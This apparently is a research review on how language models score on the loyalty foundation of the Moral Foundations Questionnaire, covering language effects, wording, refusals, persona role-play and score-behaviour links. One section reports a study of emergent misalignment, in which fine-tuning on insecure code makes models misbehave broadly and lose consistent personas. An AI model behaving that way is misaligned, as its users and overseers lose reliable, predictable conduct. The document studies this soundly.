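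Which group a model appears closer to also depends on how distance is measured. Abdulhai and colleagues summed the distances across the five foundations. By that measure, any respondent who scores above both groups on every foundation is nearer to conservatives, whatever their priorities, because conservatives' five scores add up to more than liberals'. In Smith-Vaniz and colleagues' human data, the conservative total is about 0.93 points higher. Their models scored above both groups on every foundation, with a total distance of about 4.4 from liberals (5 × 0.88) and 3.5 from conservatives (5 × 0.70). Apart from rounding, the higher conservative total accounts for the whole difference between the two distances.

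Loyalty also contributes little to such totals. Gemma 4's differences from the Norwegians add up to 23.1 points, and loyalty accounts for 2.6 of them (11%).

The chatbots' descriptions of their own politics fit the liberal reading better. After each round of vignettes, Oliver and colleagues asked the chatbot to sum up its political ideology in a sentence, and 21 of the 30 replies were progressive. But how a model describes its politics is weak evidence of how it rates loyalty.

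### Does the default change with the language?

Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave the MFQ-2 to four models in eight languages, 100 times per language. The models are now old, but the study is unusually useful because it lists every loyalty score. The last column below is calculated from those scores. It compares languages after subtracting each model's average across all six MFQ-2 foundations in that language from its loyalty score.

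| Model | Lowest loyalty score | Highest loyalty score | Range | Range after the subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.46 (Spanish) | 4.40 (Russian) | 1.94 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.21 (Chinese and Spanish) | 3.92 (English) | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.89 (Chinese) | 3.96 (English) | 2.07 | 0.78 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 1.95 (Arabic) | 3.72 (French) | 1.77 | 0.62 |

Much of the difference in loyalty scores between languages comes from how high a model rates everything in each language. The scores range by about 2 points, which is large on a scale of 1 to 5. Taken alone, GPT-3.5's scores would suggest that it is indifferent to loyalty in Spanish and devoted to it in Russian, but its scores on the other five foundations were also at least a point higher in Russian. Subtracting the overall averages shrinks the range by about two-thirds for three of the models and by about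 40% for GPT-4o mini.

The translations could have caused some of the differences between languages. Aksoy used official translations of the questionnaire, but machine-translated the instructions and had native speakers check them. If the phrase for "describes me fairly well" is a little stronger in one language than in another, the model may choose it less often, whatever the statement. The remaining differences of 0.4 to 0.8 points are harder to dismiss, though no language consistently scored highest or lowest.

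Aksoy also compared the models with 100 people for each of six languages. With all six languages combined, Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo differed significantly from people on loyalty, but GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 did not. GPT-3.5's result is partly due to averaging, since its very low Spanish score and very high Russian score partly cancel out.

Newer models don't necessarily shift in the same direction. All four of Aksoy's models scored lower on loyalty in Chinese than in English, both before and after the subtraction. Shao and colleagues' nine models overall scored higher on loyalty in Chinese. The two studies used different versions of the questionnaire, and Shao and colleagues' models left more items unanswered in English than in Chinese, so their loyalty averages in the two languages may be based on different items.

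### Option order, wording and refusals

Small changes to the form of a question can greatly alter a model's moral answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an earlier experiment in which models decided who should die when a self-driving car's brakes fail. Changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed the results. They also found that the original experiment hadn't spread the potential victims' characteristics evenly across the labels. If elderly people survive more often under "Case 1", a model that tends to answer "Case 1" whatever the scenario will seem to favour the elderly. With balanced scenarios, some models had no significant preference on several characteristics.

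None of these dilemmas concerned loyalty, and the models are old. But Oh and Demberg found that the same models answered accurately under every wording when the scenario contained no real dilemma. Some loyalty items are closer to a dilemma because they ask whether the group should come before the individual, so they are presumably more sensitive to wording than an item about compassion, which few models would treat as a dilemma.

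For the MFQ, Andersen and Dichas tested four versions of the short cue that comes just before the answer, such as the Norwegian for "Answer:". They reported results for two models. The ranking of the foundations stayed much the same, but the scores shifted, and without any cue one model chose "1" almost every time. Both models had failed the attention checks, so we can infer little about Gemma 4 from these results.

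Refusals affect loyalty more than most other concerns. When a model gave no valid answer, Shao and colleagues asked again, and recorded the item as unanswered if that failed too. This happened for 26.67% of the loyalty items (144 out of 540). The rate was 21.67% for purity and, based on the figure for the whole questionnaire, averaged about 9% for care, fairness and authority. Shao and colleagues suggest that some items require the model to identify with a social group. For example, "I am proud of my country's history" is a problem because a model has no country.

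Leaving out an item like that can change the score by more than the loyalty gap between human liberals and conservatives. Suppose a model would rate five loyalty items 3 and the item about its country 0, for a score of 2.5. If it declines to answer the country item and the researchers average the rest, its score is 3.0. Across the study's seven questionnaires, DeepSeek-V3.2 left 37.81% of the items unanswered and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only 1.94%, so two models' loyalty scores may not cover the same questions.

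Preventing refusals creates other problems. Aksoy's prompt banned words such as "cannot" and "unable", and told the model not to include negative sentences about the subject. That last rule might have discouraged the answer "Does not describe me at all", although Llama 3.1's average of 1.33 for equality in Arabic shows that models could still give very low ratings. Andersen and Dichas looked only at the probabilities of the digits 1 to 6 as the model's next word, which always produces a score, even if the model would have written a sentence in Norwegian instead.

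Some models answer near the middle of the scale whatever the item, and this is hardest to notice in loyalty scores. On the Norwegian scale, such a model scores 21 on every foundation, which is 5.7 points below the human average for care but only 0.6 below the loyalty average. On the American scale of 0 to 5, it scores 2.5, almost exactly the average loyalty score of the conservatives in the 2012 data. A default loyalty score close to a human average therefore means little unless the model also passes the attention checks.

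### The assistant behind the default

None of these prompts assigned a political identity or a biography, but they addressed the model in different ways. Aksoy asked how well each statement "describes you or your opinions", while Shao and colleagues told the model to answer as an AI. Oliver and colleagues told it that it was taking part in a study of ethical decision-making. They also point out that public chatbots may have hidden instructions from their developers, which could affect the ratings.

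Even without instructions, most of the models would have answered as the assistants their developers trained them to be. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) treats MFQ scores without a persona as those of the "default Assistant persona". The study compared GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 before and after further training on insecure code. Before this training, the models emphasized care and fairness more than authority and purity. Afterwards, the lower scores rose towards the top of the scale in most of the models, and the differences between foundations shrank. The prompts assigned no identity before or after, so the change came from the training.

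## How much of a loyalty score comes from the model and how much from the persona?

When a model answers the MFQ in character, its loyalty score seems to depend more on the character than on the model. Most of the evidence comes from one paper. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) tested 15 models, each answering the MFQ as 100 personas. The models differed much more in how consistently they answered as one persona than in how much their answers changed between personas. Claude models, for example, gave almost exactly the same loyalty ratings each time they played the same persona, but their ratings changed about as much as other models' did when the persona changed.

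### The personas and the two measures

The personas came from a collection of a billion that Tao Ge and colleagues built to generate synthetic data. Most are a single phrase or sentence, such as "a senior tour guide specialized in Himalayan flora" or a teacher who runs an after-school cooking club, and none of the personas is labeled "liberal" or "conservative".

Each prompt contained one persona and one MFQ item. The model had to give a rating from 0 to 5 and then its reasoning. With 30 items, 100 personas and ten repetitions, each model gave 30,000 ratings. The temperature was 0.1, low enough that a model nearly always picks its most likely rating.

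Moral robustness measures how stable the answers are while the persona stays the same. For each combination of persona and item, Costa and colleagues took the standard deviation of the ten ratings. They averaged these standard deviations to get σ̄ and defined robustness as its inverse:

R = 1 ÷ σ̄

A model whose ratings typically vary by 0.25 points from one repetition to the next has a robustness of 4.

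Moral susceptibility measures how much the answers change between personas. For each item, the researchers averaged the ten ratings for each persona, then took the standard deviation of the 100 averages, which they call τ:

S = the average of τ over all the items

The loyalty versions of both measures use only the six loyalty items. S is computed item by item, so it can be larger than the standard deviation of the loyalty score, but never smaller. If one persona cares about love of country but not about betrayal, and another the reverse, both items vary while their average may not. If all six items varied equally and independently, the standard deviation of the loyalty score would be only about 40% of S.

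### Reading the ratings from probabilities

For the OpenAI models, Costa and colleagues also calculated both measures from the probabilities that a model gives to each rating as its next token. The mean is a probability-weighted average, much like Kirgis's scores. If p(n) is the probability of rating n, then:

variance = sum of (n − mean)² × p(n)

This method needs one query instead of ten, and the researchers can recalculate the result for any temperature. (OpenAI's interface lists only the 20 likeliest tokens. A rating missing from the list gets the lowest probability on it, which slightly overstates the variation.)

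The low sampling temperature also helps explain how robustness can get so high. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model rates a loyalty item 3 with probability 0.6 and 4 with probability 0.4. The standard deviation is 0.49. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability of a 3 rises to 0.98 and the standard deviation falls to 0.13. If the probabilities had started at 0.8 and 0.2, the standard deviation would fall to 0.001. So a model can have very high robustness at a temperature of 0.1 even if its probabilities at a temperature of 1 only moderately favor one answer.

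Robustness is therefore meaningful only at a stated temperature, although the order of the OpenAI models didn't change across the temperatures tested. Repeated sampling from the smallest models at higher temperatures agreed well with the calculated values. This check didn't include the Claude models.

### Family, size and the loyalty figures

Over all five foundations, robustness ranged from about 3.3 to 108, and model family accounted for 96% of the variation (on a logarithmic scale). Susceptibility ranged only from 0.66 to 1.04, with no statistically significant difference between families. The figures for loyalty alone look similar:

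| Model | Loyalty robustness (R) | Typical variation within a persona (1 ÷ R) | Loyalty susceptibility (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 112.50 | 0.01 | 0.876 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.17 | 0.01 | 0.923 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.88 | 0.04 | 0.893 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 15.47 | 0.06 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 13.79 | 0.07 | 0.707 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.46 | 0.08 | 1.013 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 11.64 | 0.09 | 0.974 |
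| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.85 | 0.10 | 1.199 |
| GPT-4o | 9.51 | 0.11 | 0.941 |
| Grok 4 | 3.96 | 0.25 | 0.812 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.90 | 0.26 | 0.845 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 3.89 | 0.26 | 0.929 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.50 | 0.29 | 0.856 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 3.07 | 0.33 | 0.975 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.98 | 0.34 | 0.783 |

Robustness on loyalty varies across models by a factor of about 38, but susceptibility by a factor of only 1.8. The order of the two Claude models is uncertain because Sonnet's figure has a standard error of about 32. Even for DeepSeek V3, scores vary more than twice as much between personas as within one.

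Companies don't always publish parameter counts, so the researchers ranked models by size within each series, such as GPT-4.1 Nano, Mini and full. For DeepSeek, they used the order of versions. Size had no systematic effect on robustness. Susceptibility rose by 0.056 per step up in size, which was not statistically significant. The paper doesn't report the same regression for the loyalty figures above, but running it gives a steeper rise of about 0.11 per step, with a standard error of 0.05, which still falls short of the usual threshold for significance. For Claude and Grok 4, however, the smaller model is more susceptible on loyalty.

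The claims in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* have softened between versions. An earlier abstract, on the NeurIPS conference website, reports a clear effect of model size on susceptibility and a correlation between robustness and susceptibility whose direction depends on the moral foundation. The current version reports a mild size effect, an overall correlation of −0.03, and an association only for purity.

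An earlier analysis also dropped nine personas because models repeatedly failed to rate at least one item. The nine included a hardcore fan of the football club Galatasaray and a sceptical statistician. The current version, which uses 100 personas, gives both as examples of personas that shift the moral profile a lot, the fan towards loyalty and the statistician away from it. Two of the other seven were also devoted fans, so dropping all nine probably made the models' loyalty scores look less susceptible to personas than they were.

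### Splitting a loyalty score into parts

Robustness and susceptibility describe one model at a time. To compare the model's contribution with the persona's, we need several models to play the same personas. Here are invented loyalty scores for two models, three personas and three repetitions:

| Persona | Model A, three runs | Model A average | Model B, three runs | Model B average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
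| Football fan | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Tour guide | 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Statistician | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 | 2.5 |
| All personas | | 3.0 | | 3.0 |

Each score is a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + persona effect + interaction + noise

The overall average is 3.0, and each model also averages 3.0, so the model effect is zero. The fan persona averages 4.0 across the two models, so its effect is +1.0. Model B averages 3.5 as the fan, 0.5 below the 4.0 expected from those two effects, so the interaction is −0.5. Its third run as the fan scored 0.5 above its 3.5 average, which is noise. That run's score is therefore 3.0 + 0 + 1.0 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 4.0.

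Squaring these effects and adding them up over all 18 scores gives each part's share of the variation. The persona effect accounts for 73%, the interaction for 18%, noise for 9% and the model effect for none.

A model effect is the part of the score that stays with the model whichever persona it plays. If Model A scored half a point higher than Model B as all three personas, that would be some evidence that the model has a loyalty level of its own. That level still wouldn't be the default score, which has to be measured by running the model with no persona. The persona effect reflects what the models have in common, which here is that both portray a football fan as more loyal than a statistician, and it isn't evidence about either model's default.

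The interaction is harder to interpret. Model B's scores stay close to 3.0 for every persona, perhaps because its default pulls them toward that value or because it makes little use of the persona. A default score near 3.0 would fit the first explanation but wouldn't rule out the second.

When the persona changes, Model A's loyalty score moves three times as far as Model B's. The two models have the same average score, so reporting only the averages would make them look equally loyal. Model A gives the same answer every time under a given persona, but this consistency doesn't mean that its answers stay the same across personas. Testing only one persona could therefore make Model A's view of loyalty seem firmer than Model B's.

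Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, has the highest loyalty robustness of the 15 models, but its loyalty susceptibility of 0.876 is close to the average of 0.894. Across all the models, the correlation between the two loyalty measures is about 0.03, calculated from the table above with robustness on a logarithmic scale.

Susceptibility also combines the persona effect with the interaction, so two models could have the same S even if one gave its highest loyalty score to the fan and the other to the statistician. In practice, the models seem to score the most extreme personas similarly. The Galatasaray fan averaged 4.72 out of 5 across the models, which is hardly possible unless nearly all of them scored that persona high.

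### A split of real scores

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente's 2026 follow-up, contains enough loyalty scores to try this split on real models. In its first version, four models answered the MFQ as eight toxic characters, which the researchers had GPT-5.4 invent:

| Persona | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (default score) | 2.92 | 1.48 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
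| Vindictive gossip columnist | 2.52 | 2.07 | 2.38 | 1.67 |
| Authoritarian school principal | 4.93 | 4.62 | 4.67 | 3.75 |
| Xenophobic radio host | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.05 |
| Corrupt gang enforcer | 4.63 | 4.33 | 4.47 | 3.67 |
| Ruthless hedge-fund executive | 2.32 | 3.15 | 2.72 | 0.83 |
| Fanatical purity preacher | 3.33 | 2.85 | 3.90 | 1.67 |
| Vengeful prison guard | 3.88 | 3.70 | 3.62 | 1.67 |
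| Cult lieutenant | 4.02 | 2.87 | 3.43 | 2.50 |

The paper doesn't split the variation in scores between persona and model. By the same arithmetic as before, leaving out the default row, about 69% comes from the persona, 24% from the model, and 8% from their interaction and any remaining noise. Nearly all of the model effect comes from Qwen3, which averages 1.25 points lower than the other three models. Without Qwen3, the persona accounts for 91% of the variation and the model for about 1%.

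Qwen3 gave these characters lower ratings than the other models did on all five foundations, so much of its difference in loyalty isn't specific to loyalty. If we subtract each model's average across the foundations, Qwen3's loyalty score is only about 0.35 points below the others'.

The models ranked differently by default score than by average score in character. Qwen3 has the highest default and the lowest average in character. GPT-4.1 has the lowest default, but in character it comes within 0.3 points of DeepSeek and GPT-4o. If each model's default loyalty had raised or lowered its score in every persona, the order would have been roughly the same with and without personas. Four models are too few to settle this, and the default may affect scores less with personas this extreme than with a milder one, such as a tour guide.

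The cult lieutenant is described as someone who "treats betrayal as the worst possible sin", yet all four models gave the school principal a higher loyalty score. This is probably because some of the MFQ's loyalty items are about one's country, which may not matter much to someone devoted to a cult leader.

### What further training does to loyalty

Costa and Vicente used the insecure-code training to produce emergent misalignment, in which narrow, harmful training makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. As a control, they trained another copy of each model on secure code. For loyalty, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* gives these figures:

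| Model | S, original | S, secure code | S, insecure code | R, original | R, secure code | R, insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.93 | 1.10 | 0.88 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.41 | 12.5 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.39 | 9.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.12 | 1.26 | 24.2 | 4.3 | 2.7 |

Insecure code raised loyalty susceptibility by 24% to 48% in three of the models, while secure code had much less effect on them. Robustness fell with both kinds of code. It fell about equally with each in GPT-4o, and more with secure code in DeepSeek. So in these two models, inconsistent answers about loyalty are not a specific sign of misalignment.

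In the 2025 paper, Costa and colleagues inferred that post-training (the later training that makes a model an assistant) mostly determines robustness and pretraining mostly determines susceptibility, because robustness depends heavily on model family and susceptibility doesn't. Differences between families are weak evidence for this, since models from one company often share pretraining data as well. The 2026 experiment, which is more direct, confirms that later training can change robustness a great deal but shows that it can change susceptibility too.

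Costa and Vicente attribute these changes to persona-model collapse, in which training on insecure code damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. The fall in robustness fits this explanation well, but the rise in susceptibility (S) is harder to interpret because bigger differences between personas could also mean sharper role-play. Costa and Vicente treat an S far outside the usual range as a sign that the differences have become disordered. One way to check is to see whether the personas with the highest loyalty scores before training still had the highest afterwards.

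A default loyalty score can also be consistent across repetitions without being stable under further training. Training on insecure code raised DeepSeek's default score by about two points, and the model then gave every loyalty item a 5 in all ten repetitions.

### General-purpose and political personas

The results for the 100 personas only partly show how political personas would affect loyalty scores. A few of the 100 have political or religious overtones, such as a 70-year-old veteran, a deeply religious family member and an "eco-conscious local". But the loyalty scores that Costa and colleagues list for individual personas mostly follow the attachments in the descriptions. After the Galatasaray fan, the highest are 4.44 for a resident who takes local pride seriously and 4.00 for an elderly lifelong resident of Mexico City. The lowest is 2.28, for a critic who thinks an author relies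 too much on plot twists. A model can produce this order without associating conservatism with loyalty.

If half the personas were liberal and half conservative, with no other differences, and every item moved in the same direction, loyalty susceptibility (S) would be half the loyalty gap. The human gap of about 0.3 would give an S of 0.15, and the gap of 0.89 that Smith-Vaniz and colleagues' models produced with political labels would give 0.44. The average S in Costa and colleagues' study is twice that, at 0.89. The studies used different models, so this comparison is only rough, but ordinary variety in jobs, hobbies and hometowns seems to move loyalty ratings more than a political label does.

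A direct test would add a political label to each of the 100 personas, so that every model answered, for example, as a liberal Galatasaray fan and as a conservative one. No published study seems to have done this.

The general-purpose personas do show that giving a model any identity tends to raise its loyalty score. Loyalty averaged 2.45 without a persona and 3.16 across the personas, a difference of 0.71. Purity rose by 0.46 and authority by 0.34, while care and fairness hardly changed. Costa and colleagues say purity had the largest relative difference, but by their own figures loyalty's was larger (29% against 24%). The average without a persona includes three GPT-5 models that aren't among the 15 above, and leaving them out reduces the loyalty difference to about 0.6.

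The rise makes sense because a persona often comes with a hometown, a family or a team to be loyal to, and an AI assistant has none of these. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues' liberal label lowered the loyalty score, so the rise isn't universal. Still, if a conservative persona scores 0.7 points above a model's default, the difference may have nothing to do with the persona's politics.

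## Does a persona's loyalty score predict what the model chooses?

The evidence so far suggests that a persona's loyalty score does not reliably predict what the model chooses. In the earliest experiment, a prompt that raised a GPT-3 model's loyalty score made it give more to charity, but a conservative label made it give far less. Later studies found weak links between the values models endorse in general and their answers about specific cases. None of these studies seems to have given a political persona both a loyalty questionnaire and a choice in which loyalty conflicts with something else, so the question is still mostly open.

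### The donation experiment

Abdulhai and colleagues ran the experiment on DaVinci2, the GPT-3 model they had also tested with political labels. They used an existing dialogue task in which a non-profit employee tries to persuade someone to donate to Save the Children. The prompt began with a political label or one of the sentences that had most raised the model's score on a particular moral foundation. The researchers supplied the employee's side of the conversation, and if the model agreed to donate, it could choose $10, $20, $50, $100 or $250.

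| Prompt | What it was meant to bring out | Mean donation | Reported spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You would sacrifice yourself for your country." | Loyalty | $144.87 | ±6.35 |
| "You believe that some people are more important than others." | Purity | $112.45 | ±14.91 |
| "You believe the rich and poor should be treated with equity." | Fairness | $108.07 | ±17.15 |
| "You believe in traditional roles." | Authority | $97.71 | ±35.91 |
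| "You are politically liberal." | Liberal identity | $95.86 | ±7.61 |
| None | | $92.66 | ±15.17 |
| "You do not like to cause harm." | Care | $88.09 | ±34.64 |
| "You are politically moderate." | Moderate identity | $79.36 | ±10.43 |
| "You are politically conservative." | Conservative identity | $23.93 | ±50.81 |

Compared with no prompt, the loyalty sentence raised the average donation by 56% and the conservative label lowered it by 74%. Conservatives tend to score higher on loyalty, so one would expect both prompts to change donations in the same direction. The authority and purity sentences also raised donations, so the conservative label had the opposite effect from the sentences for all three binding foundations.

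Abdulhai and colleagues call these results somewhat contradictory, and cite a 2021 meta-analysis by Yang and Liu as evidence that American conservatives donate more than liberals. To explain the results, they suggest that the conservative label had made the model's moral profile less like a real conservative's. But if the label produced a caricature of a conservative, I would expect that caricature to be more loyal, not less.

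The conservative persona declined to donate anything in 7 out of 10 runs. In the published example, the employee asks whether the model is interested in protecting children's rights, and it replies that it is not interested in donating, before the employee has named the charity or asked for money. The persona's average donation across all runs was $23.93. If 70% of the runs ended at $0, the rest must have averaged about $80 (23.93 ÷ 0.3), almost exactly what the moderate persona gave. So the label mainly changed whether the model would donate at all. The refusals point to a simpler explanation than loyalty, since a stereotype about how conservatives respond to campaigners could produce them.

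There were few runs, and the exact number is unclear. The method section describes 20 per prompt, but "7/10" may mean there were only ten. If the ±50.81 is a standard deviation across runs, the margin of error on the conservative average is roughly $24 with 20 runs and $36 with ten. Either way, the drop from $92.66 is probably not due to chance, but the conservative average of $23.93 is very imprecise.

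The ±6.35 for the loyalty sentence can't be the spread of individual donations. The model had no option between $100 and $250, so donations averaging $144.87 must have a standard deviation of at least $69. The researchers probably averaged the probabilities the model gave to each amount. If so, the small spread means those probabilities were stable, not that the model kept choosing similar amounts.

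Donating to a children's charity is also a poor test of group loyalty. Save the Children works around the world, so most of the children it helps don't belong to the donor's own group, and a strongly loyal person might prefer a local cause. The loyalty sentence is about sacrifice as well as country, and a model could easily extend that to giving away money. A useful comparison would have been "You are a team player", another loyalty sentence the researchers had tried on the questionnaire. Asking the model to divide a sum between children in its persona's own country and children elsewhere would have been even better.

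Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that differences in questionnaire scores correspond to differences in behaviour. Their prompts changed both, but a prompt can change a score and a donation separately, and the results with the conservative label suggest that the score would be a poor predictor of the donation.

### From general values to specific judgments

Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, looked for a more direct link. They gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 the MFQ and 68 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes in the same conversation, with no persona. The models rated how wrong the act in each vignette was, from 1 to 5. The researchers ran 200 conversations per model, half with the questionnaire first, and treated each as a separate participant. Dropping invalid answers left 158 conversations for Claude and up to 189 for GPT-4.

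They then tested whether the model rated disloyal acts more harshly in conversations where the loyalty score was higher, holding the other four foundation scores constant.

| Model | Loyalty score's coefficient | Standard error | Variation in loyalty judgments explained by all five scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 5% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 10% |

In the human study they used for comparison, the five scores explained between 17% and 38% of the variation, depending on the foundation.

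Loyalty was the only foundation on which GPT-4's questionnaire score predicted the matching judgments. The link is statistically significant but weak, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.19 once the other scores are held constant. It could also be due to chance, since two of the 35 coefficients in the GPT-4 analysis passed the usual 5% threshold, and one or two would be expected to pass by luck.

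Claude's loyalty result isn't significant. Its purity score predicted its loyalty judgments better than its loyalty score did, and also predicted every other kind of judgment. Perhaps Claude was stricter about everything in some conversations than in others.

Nunes and colleagues conclude that both models are moral hypocrites, because they endorse general values that they don't apply to particular cases. I don't think the correlations can show this. People differ in how much they care about loyalty, so their questionnaire answers and their judgments can rise and fall together. Conversations with one model under the same instructions differ only in question order and random variation between answers. A model with a perfectly fixed and coherent view of loyalty would show hardly any correlation, because its answers would hardly vary.

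Personas would provide the missing variation in loyalty scores. If a football fan persona scores 4.7 and a statistician persona scores 2.3, we can test whether the model also judges betrayal more harshly as the football fan.

We also shouldn't expect too much consistency between a persona's loyalty score and its choices. People aren't very consistent either, so a persona whose score predicted its choices almost perfectly would be less like a person. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared answers to a standard values questionnaire with choices in scenarios, and found an average correlation of 0.32 for ten language models and 0.41 for people. However, the human sample had only 47 participants, and the questionnaire didn't measure moral foundations.

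### Moral profiles in small models

*Evaluating the Value-Action Gap in Small Language Models using Moral Foundations Theory* (Lekkerkerker, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from TU Delft, did use personas. It adapts a method from *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) and covers three models with one to three billion parameters each, which is very small by current standards.

Each persona was a moral profile that set six foundations, including liberty, to high or low, giving 64 combinations. A profile with high loyalty valued words such as "homeland", "family" and "group", and was sensitive to "betray" and "traitor". The models answered two kinds of question for each of 616 scenarios, which paired 56 values with 11 areas of life. One kind asked them to rate their agreement with a value such as equality, and the other asked them to pick one of six actions, from strongly in line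 with the value to strongly against it. Lekkerkerker ran each question three times with the options shuffled and usually took the majority answer.

The main measure, F1, compares the two answers after reducing each to "agree" or "disagree":

F1 = 2 × (scenarios with two disagreements) ÷ (2 × scenarios with two disagreements + contradictions)

A contradiction is a scenario in which the model agrees with the value but picks an action against it, or the reverse. The last column below is based on the number of contradictions Lekkerkerker reports for each model when run without a profile.

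| Model | F1, no profile | F1, only loyalty high | Stated value and action matched, no profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.160 | 0.156 | 68% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.139 | 0.109 | 90% |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 0.337 | 0.321 | 22% |

The loyalty profile slightly lowered F1 in all three models. But F1 is misleading here because it doesn't count cases where a model agrees with a value and then acts on it. Lekkerkerker notes that it penalizes models that rarely disagree. Qwen has the best F1 and by far the most contradictions, 480 out of 616. Its F1 implies that Qwen disagreed with the stated value in 599 of the 616 scenarios, and then picked an action that supported the value in 477 of those.

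A second measure, the distance between the two answers on the six-point scale, doesn't show a consistent loyalty effect either. Of the 64 profiles, 32 had high loyalty and 32 had low loyalty. In Llama, 24 of the high-loyalty profiles and 17 of the low-loyalty profiles narrowed the distance compared with no profile. In Qwen, the counts were 19 and 20. In Gemma, only one profile narrowed the distance, and it had low loyalty.

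Both measures compare the model's action with its own stated view. The profile can change the view as well as the action, so neither measure shows whether a loyal persona chose loyal actions. The second question also named the value and asked which action was more aligned with it, so the model was matching an action to a value more than deciding what to do.

The same problem affects the thesis's one finding about loyalty. Lekkerkerker ranked the 56 values by the distance between statement and action, and "Loyal" ranked almost the same with profiles as without. Lekkerkerker interprets this as resistance to prompting, but the distance would also stay the same if a profile made a model endorse loyalty more and act more loyally to the same extent. The dataset is public, and comparing the actions that models chose with high-loyalty and low-loyalty profiles in the 11 scenarios about loyalty would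 show which explanation is right.

### Do political personas favour their own side?

In the closest experiment with political personas, *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) had simulated Democrats and Republicans play two games with money. In the dictator game, a player divides a sum with someone else. In the trust game, a player sends money, which is tripled, and the recipient decides how much to return. They measured favouritism by how much more a player gave or sent to someone from their own party than to someone from the other.

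The researchers tested three pretrained models without assistant training and assigned identities in several ways. The results for two of these ways are shown below, averaged over the three models. The short biographies give the persona's demographics and party in the second person ("You are a Republican"). The long backstories come from simulated life interviews and are matched to the demographics of real participants. The years are those of the human studies that the simulations imitated.

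| Game | Player's party | Real people | Short biographies | Long backstories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator, 2014 | Democratic | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Dictator, 2014 | Republican | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Dictator, 2019 | Democratic | 2.46 | 1.91 | 2.60 |
| Dictator, 2019 | Republican | 2.33 | 1.55 | 2.13 |
| Trust, 2015 | Democratic | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Trust, 2015 | Republican | 1.22 | 0.91 | 1.13 |
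| Trust, 2019 | Democratic | 2.11 | 1.69 | 1.93 |
| Trust, 2019 | Republican | 1.76 | 0.97 | 1.56 |

All the personas favoured their own side on average, but those with short biographies did so less than real people in every row. By contrast, Smith-Vaniz and colleagues' models exaggerated the loyalty gap on the questionnaire. The two studies used different models, so the switch from ratings to choices may not fully explain the difference.

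In three of the four human studies, Democrats showed slightly more party favouritism than Republicans, and the personas differed in the same direction. Conservatives' higher loyalty scores apparently don't carry over to party favouritism even in people, so a faithful simulation shouldn't show that link either. But party is only one kind of group, and the MFQ's loyalty items are mostly about country, family and groups in general.

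The personas' favouritism also depended heavily on reminders. These results come from prompts that stated the year and repeated the persona's identity and party during the game. Without the year or the reminders, Mistral-Small's Republican personas gave equal amounts to both parties in the 2014 dictator game, though its Democratic personas still favoured their own. The wording of the instructions mattered even more. In the simulated dictator games, switching from the 2014 instructions to the 2019 ones raised favouritism by 1.18, while changing the year raised it by 0.40. The 2019 instructions ended with the partner's party in bold.

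Moon and colleagues didn't report loyalty scores for their personas, so we can't tell whether the personas with higher scores favoured their party more. The games also involve little moral conflict, because giving extra to a fellow Democrat breaks no rule and the only person it might wrong is the Republican who gets less.

### Reporting a friend

Whether to report a friend's crime is a much clearer loyalty conflict. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models on this, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,296 prompts. In each prompt, someone witnesses an assault, fraud or burglary committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The model then answers one of three questions: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, or "Do you report it in that situation?"

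On average, the models chose to report in more than 90% of cases, and called reporting right about as often. They predicted that people would report only about half the time. Their predictions also responded much more to closeness, and they used more loyalty words to explain them. So the models associate friendship with staying silent, but this has little influence on what they say they would do themselves. (The wording may contribute, because the culprit is the witness's friend, and the prompt never says that the witness is "you".)

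None of the prompts assigned a persona, and the researchers leave differences between demographic groups to future work. Their result still matters for persona experiments because a model told to be a conservative might either predict what a conservative would do or keep giving the answer it considers right. In the second case, it would report nearly everyone regardless of its loyalty score.

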